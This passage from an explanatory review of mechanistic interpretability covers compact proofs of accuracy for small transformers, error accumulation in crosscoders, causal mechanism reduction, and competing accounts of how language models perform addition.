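Swaps test an explanation on examples. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) instead use explanations to prove that a network gives the right answer on at least a certain share of all inputs. Running the network on every input proves this too, but takes a lot of computation. An accurate, simple explanation should allow a much shorter proof with nearly the same guarantee. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes this as a way to assess accuracy and simplicity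 together.

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. All of them worked in much the same way. They gave each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it, then copied what they attended to. To turn this explanation into a proof, the researchers assumed that every part of the network they couldn't explain would harm its performance as much as possible.

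| Proof | Calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million lists | 140 trillion | 99.9% |
| Check only lists with at most three different numbers | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation to check fewer cases | 2 million | 70.2% |
| The same, with cruder limits on the unexplained parts | 2 million | 34.9% |

The second proof works because attention takes a weighted average. If the network is right about certain simpler lists made from a list's own numbers, it must also be right about the original list. This makes the proof about four million times shorter and lowers the guarantee by less than five percentage points. Shorter proofs rely on more of the explanation, and the guarantee gets weaker where the explanation isn't quite true. Among proofs of the same length, the guarantee was stronger for networks that matched the explanation more closely.

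This method has two advantages over swaps. A false explanation can't produce a false guarantee, because the proof holds for the real network either way. Edge cases can't go unnoticed, because the proof counts any input it can't verify as a mistake. But the guarantee covers the network's answers, not the effects of interventions, so it supports a high-level causal model only indirectly.

Compact proofs can also help to choose between rival explanations. Researchers had proposed two accounts of how small networks learn to combine permutations (ways of reordering a set of items). In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) couldn't get a useful accuracy guarantee from either account alone. Their explanation, which unifies the two, gave a proof that ran three times faster than checking every input. The proof guaranteed at least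 95 percent accuracy for 45 percent of the networks they trained on permutations of five items.

### Small errors that add up

The main obstacle to shorter proofs is that small unexplained errors accumulate. Suppose a calculation includes 10,000 errors, each either +0.01 or −0.01. If the signs are random, the errors mostly cancel and the total is typically about 1. In the worst case they all have the same sign, and the total is 100. A proof has to allow for the worst case unless the explanation rules it out.

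Gross and colleagues ran into this problem even in a one-layer network. When they simplified three of its matrices separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short explanation of why such errors cancel out. If so, a simple model could be accurate in practice even though nobody could prove its accuracy without a lot of computation.

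*Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) extends the method to language models. A *crosscoder* describes the activations at many layers using a single set of features, and the paper turns this description into a proof. The error after each layer satisfies

new error ≤ K × old error + error added at this layer

where K is the most that the layer can magnify a difference. For a model with 33 million parameters that writes children's stories, the guarantee was useful for a single MLP layer but not for the whole network.

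Much of the added error comes from features that affect the same neuron. On average, the strongest feature accounted for only 30 percent of a neuron's total input from features. A change to the crosscoder's training raised this share to 60 percent while reproducing the activations almost as accurately. In one layer, with a stronger version of this change, keeping only the strongest feature at each neuron preserved 63 percent of what the full description achieved, compared with 10 percent before. The difficulty therefore depends partly on how researchers describe a network.

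Another option is to estimate what typically happens instead of setting worst-case limits. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center developed a method that predicts the average output of wide MLPs without running them on any examples. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), they show that it needs less computation than random testing for the same accuracy. They hope that similar methods will help with rare events, which random tests usually miss. But the networks they tested had random weights, and nobody has yet shown that the approach works as well on trained networks.

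### Replacing units with simpler mechanisms

All these methods start with a high-level model that someone has proposed. *Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) instead starts with the network and makes it smaller. The method replaces some units with constants, or with weighted sums of the units it keeps, and then adjusts the remaining weights to absorb the change. The smaller network is also a simplified causal model of the original.

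In the most reliable version, each removed unit becomes a constant equal to its average. The cost of removing a unit is

variance of its activation × sum of its squared outgoing weights

Removing a unit changes the network's output little if the unit hardly varies or has little effect on later units. Some existing methods use only the variance, which can be misleading. If we multiply a unit's activation by 100 and divide its outgoing weights by 100, the network computes exactly the same thing, but the unit's variance is 10,000 times larger. When Asiaee randomly rescaled units like this, the variance method's choices before and after rescaling overlapped about as much as two random selections would. A score combining variance with effect on later units led to exactly the same choices before and after.

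Asiaee also proves a lower limit on the IIA of the reduced model. Let the *margin* be the lead of the original network's first choice over its second, and let D be the average squared difference between the two models' scores, added up over all the possible answers. Both are measured after an intervention. For any positive number ε,

IIA ≥ 1 − P(margin ≤ 2ε) − D/ε²

The two models can choose different answers only if the original's lead is at most 2ε or some score differs between them by more than ε. For example, if the lead is always greater than 2 and D is 0.05, setting ε to 1 guarantees an IIA of at least 95 percent. The guarantee is weak when the top scores are nearly tied on many inputs, one kind of edge case where even a tiny error in the simplified model can change its answer.

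Asiaee tested the method on the last layer before the output in two image classifiers. Each remaining unit had a 50 percent chance of being swapped.

| Units kept | IIA, 10 kinds of image | IIA, same network, random choice of units | IIA, 100 kinds of image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 86% | 72% | 63% |
| 50% | 68% | 54% | 37% |
| 25% | 48% | 38% | 16% |

Choosing the units carefully helps, but faithfulness falls quickly in both networks. Even the most reduced version of the first network has 64 units in this layer, and the method does not show what they represent.

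Reduced models look much better when judged by ordinary accuracy. Asiaee removed up to three quarters of the MLP units in the last block of another image classifier and retrained it. Accuracy stayed within 0.7 percentage points of the original 84.6 percent for every method of choosing which units to remove, including random choice. But the retrained network may work differently, so its accuracy is not evidence that the reduced model was faithful to the original.

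### Arithmetic as a collection of narrow rules

A network may not use a general method at all, which would be a deeper reason for simple models to lose edge cases. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, argue that language models do arithmetic with a "bag of heuristics", in which many neurons each apply a narrow rule. For example, one neuron in Llama3-8B responds to subtractions whose answer is between 150 and 180, and raises the scores of numbers in that range. For 226 − 68, several such rules each add a little to the score of 158, which ends up highest.

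For each operation, about 200 neurons per layer in the second half of the network were enough to get the right answers. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 percent of these 3,200 neurons to at least one type of rule they had defined, such as "the first number is even" or "the answer is in this range". When they switched off all the neurons of one type, accuracy fell from about 95 percent by an average of 29 percentage points on the sums that the rule applied to, and by less on other sums. Llama made mistakes because the relevant rules added slightly less to the score of the right answer, not because there were too few of them.

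Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, found something closer to a single algorithm in three models of similar size, including GPT-J, which Nikankin and colleagues also studied. They describe each number a from 0 to 99 by its size and its position on four circles:

a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T), for T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

The circle with T = 10 works like a clock face for the last digit, so 7 and 17 are at the same point. To add b, the network would turn each circle by the amount corresponding to b. These nine quantities were enough to recover most of the effect of restoring a number's complete activations in GPT-J. The researchers couldn't determine how the network combines the circles for a and b, and they think it may also use other methods.

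The two accounts may describe the same process at different levels. A neuron that responds when the answer ends in 8 applies a narrow rule. But if ten groups of neurons each respond to a different last digit, the groups together form a variable for the last digit. Small networks that learn to add on a circle, as on a clock, can also be described at two levels. Some use the *Clock* method, which multiplies inputs. Others use the *Pizza* method, which, according to *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), needs only absolute values. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) concludes that both methods carry out the same, more abstract algorithm, which narrows down the answer by combining several repeating patterns.

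Swaps can show whether a group of narrow rules acts as one variable. Baeumel, Gurgurov and colleagues (2025), in *Modular Arithmetic*, looked for separate groups of neurons that compute the units, tens and hundreds of an answer. In one example, they ran the model on 347 + 231 = 578 but replaced the units group's activations with those from 261 + 512 = 773. The model's answer changed to 573, as predicted.

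When Llama 3 8B did additions, the swap gave exactly the predicted answer 51 percent of the time for units, 33 percent for tens and 68.5 percent for hundreds. In the 70-billion-parameter version, the figures were only 24, 15 and 33.5 percent. Among the answers that combine digits from the base and source results, the predicted one gained by far the most probability, so each group does seem to specialise in a digit. But in the 8B model, the groups included about 60 percent of the MLP neurons in each layer on average. The sums also involved no carrying, which is where the digits depend on one another.

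Researchers still disagree about how language models add. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) proposes that the carry is a continuous quantity that the network rounds, rather than a yes-or-no variable. The evidence so far suggests that addition in these models is more organised than a list of unrelated rules, but no simple algorithm yet accounts for all of their addition.

### Does a long list of local models count?

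A list of local models can be written as one structural causal model, because a function may have different rules for different cases. Whether that model is *high-level* depends on its size. A list with a separate entry for every input is just a table of the network's behaviour, whereas the spoiled adding network needs only three cases, which we can replace with one extra variable.

The rules for addition in Llama fall somewhere in between. Nikankin and colleagues' account uses 3,200 neurons to cover the roughly 500,000 pairs of whole numbers whose sum is at most 1,000. The account is much shorter than a table of those sums but far longer than the method taught in schools. It simplifies the network, but it is hardly a model with few variables. It would become one if researchers could group the neurons into a few variables, such as the last digit and the approximate size, and correctly predict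 the effects of swapping their values.

When a high-level model is a list of local models, the rule that decides which one applies also counts towards its size. If the only way to tell which one applies is to run the whole network, the high-level model can't predict anything in advance. Li and colleagues' rule for Gemma avoids this problem, because anyone can check without running the network whether the right statement is among the first three or last in the list of statements.

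Specifying where a model applies partly answers Hendrycks and Hiscott's objection. Some inputs remain unexplained, but we can at least identify them. This helps with safety only if the boundary is also right for unusual inputs. Li and colleagues tested their boundaries on new prompts of the same kind as the old ones, so we don't know whether these boundaries could be used to recognise unfamiliar kinds of input.
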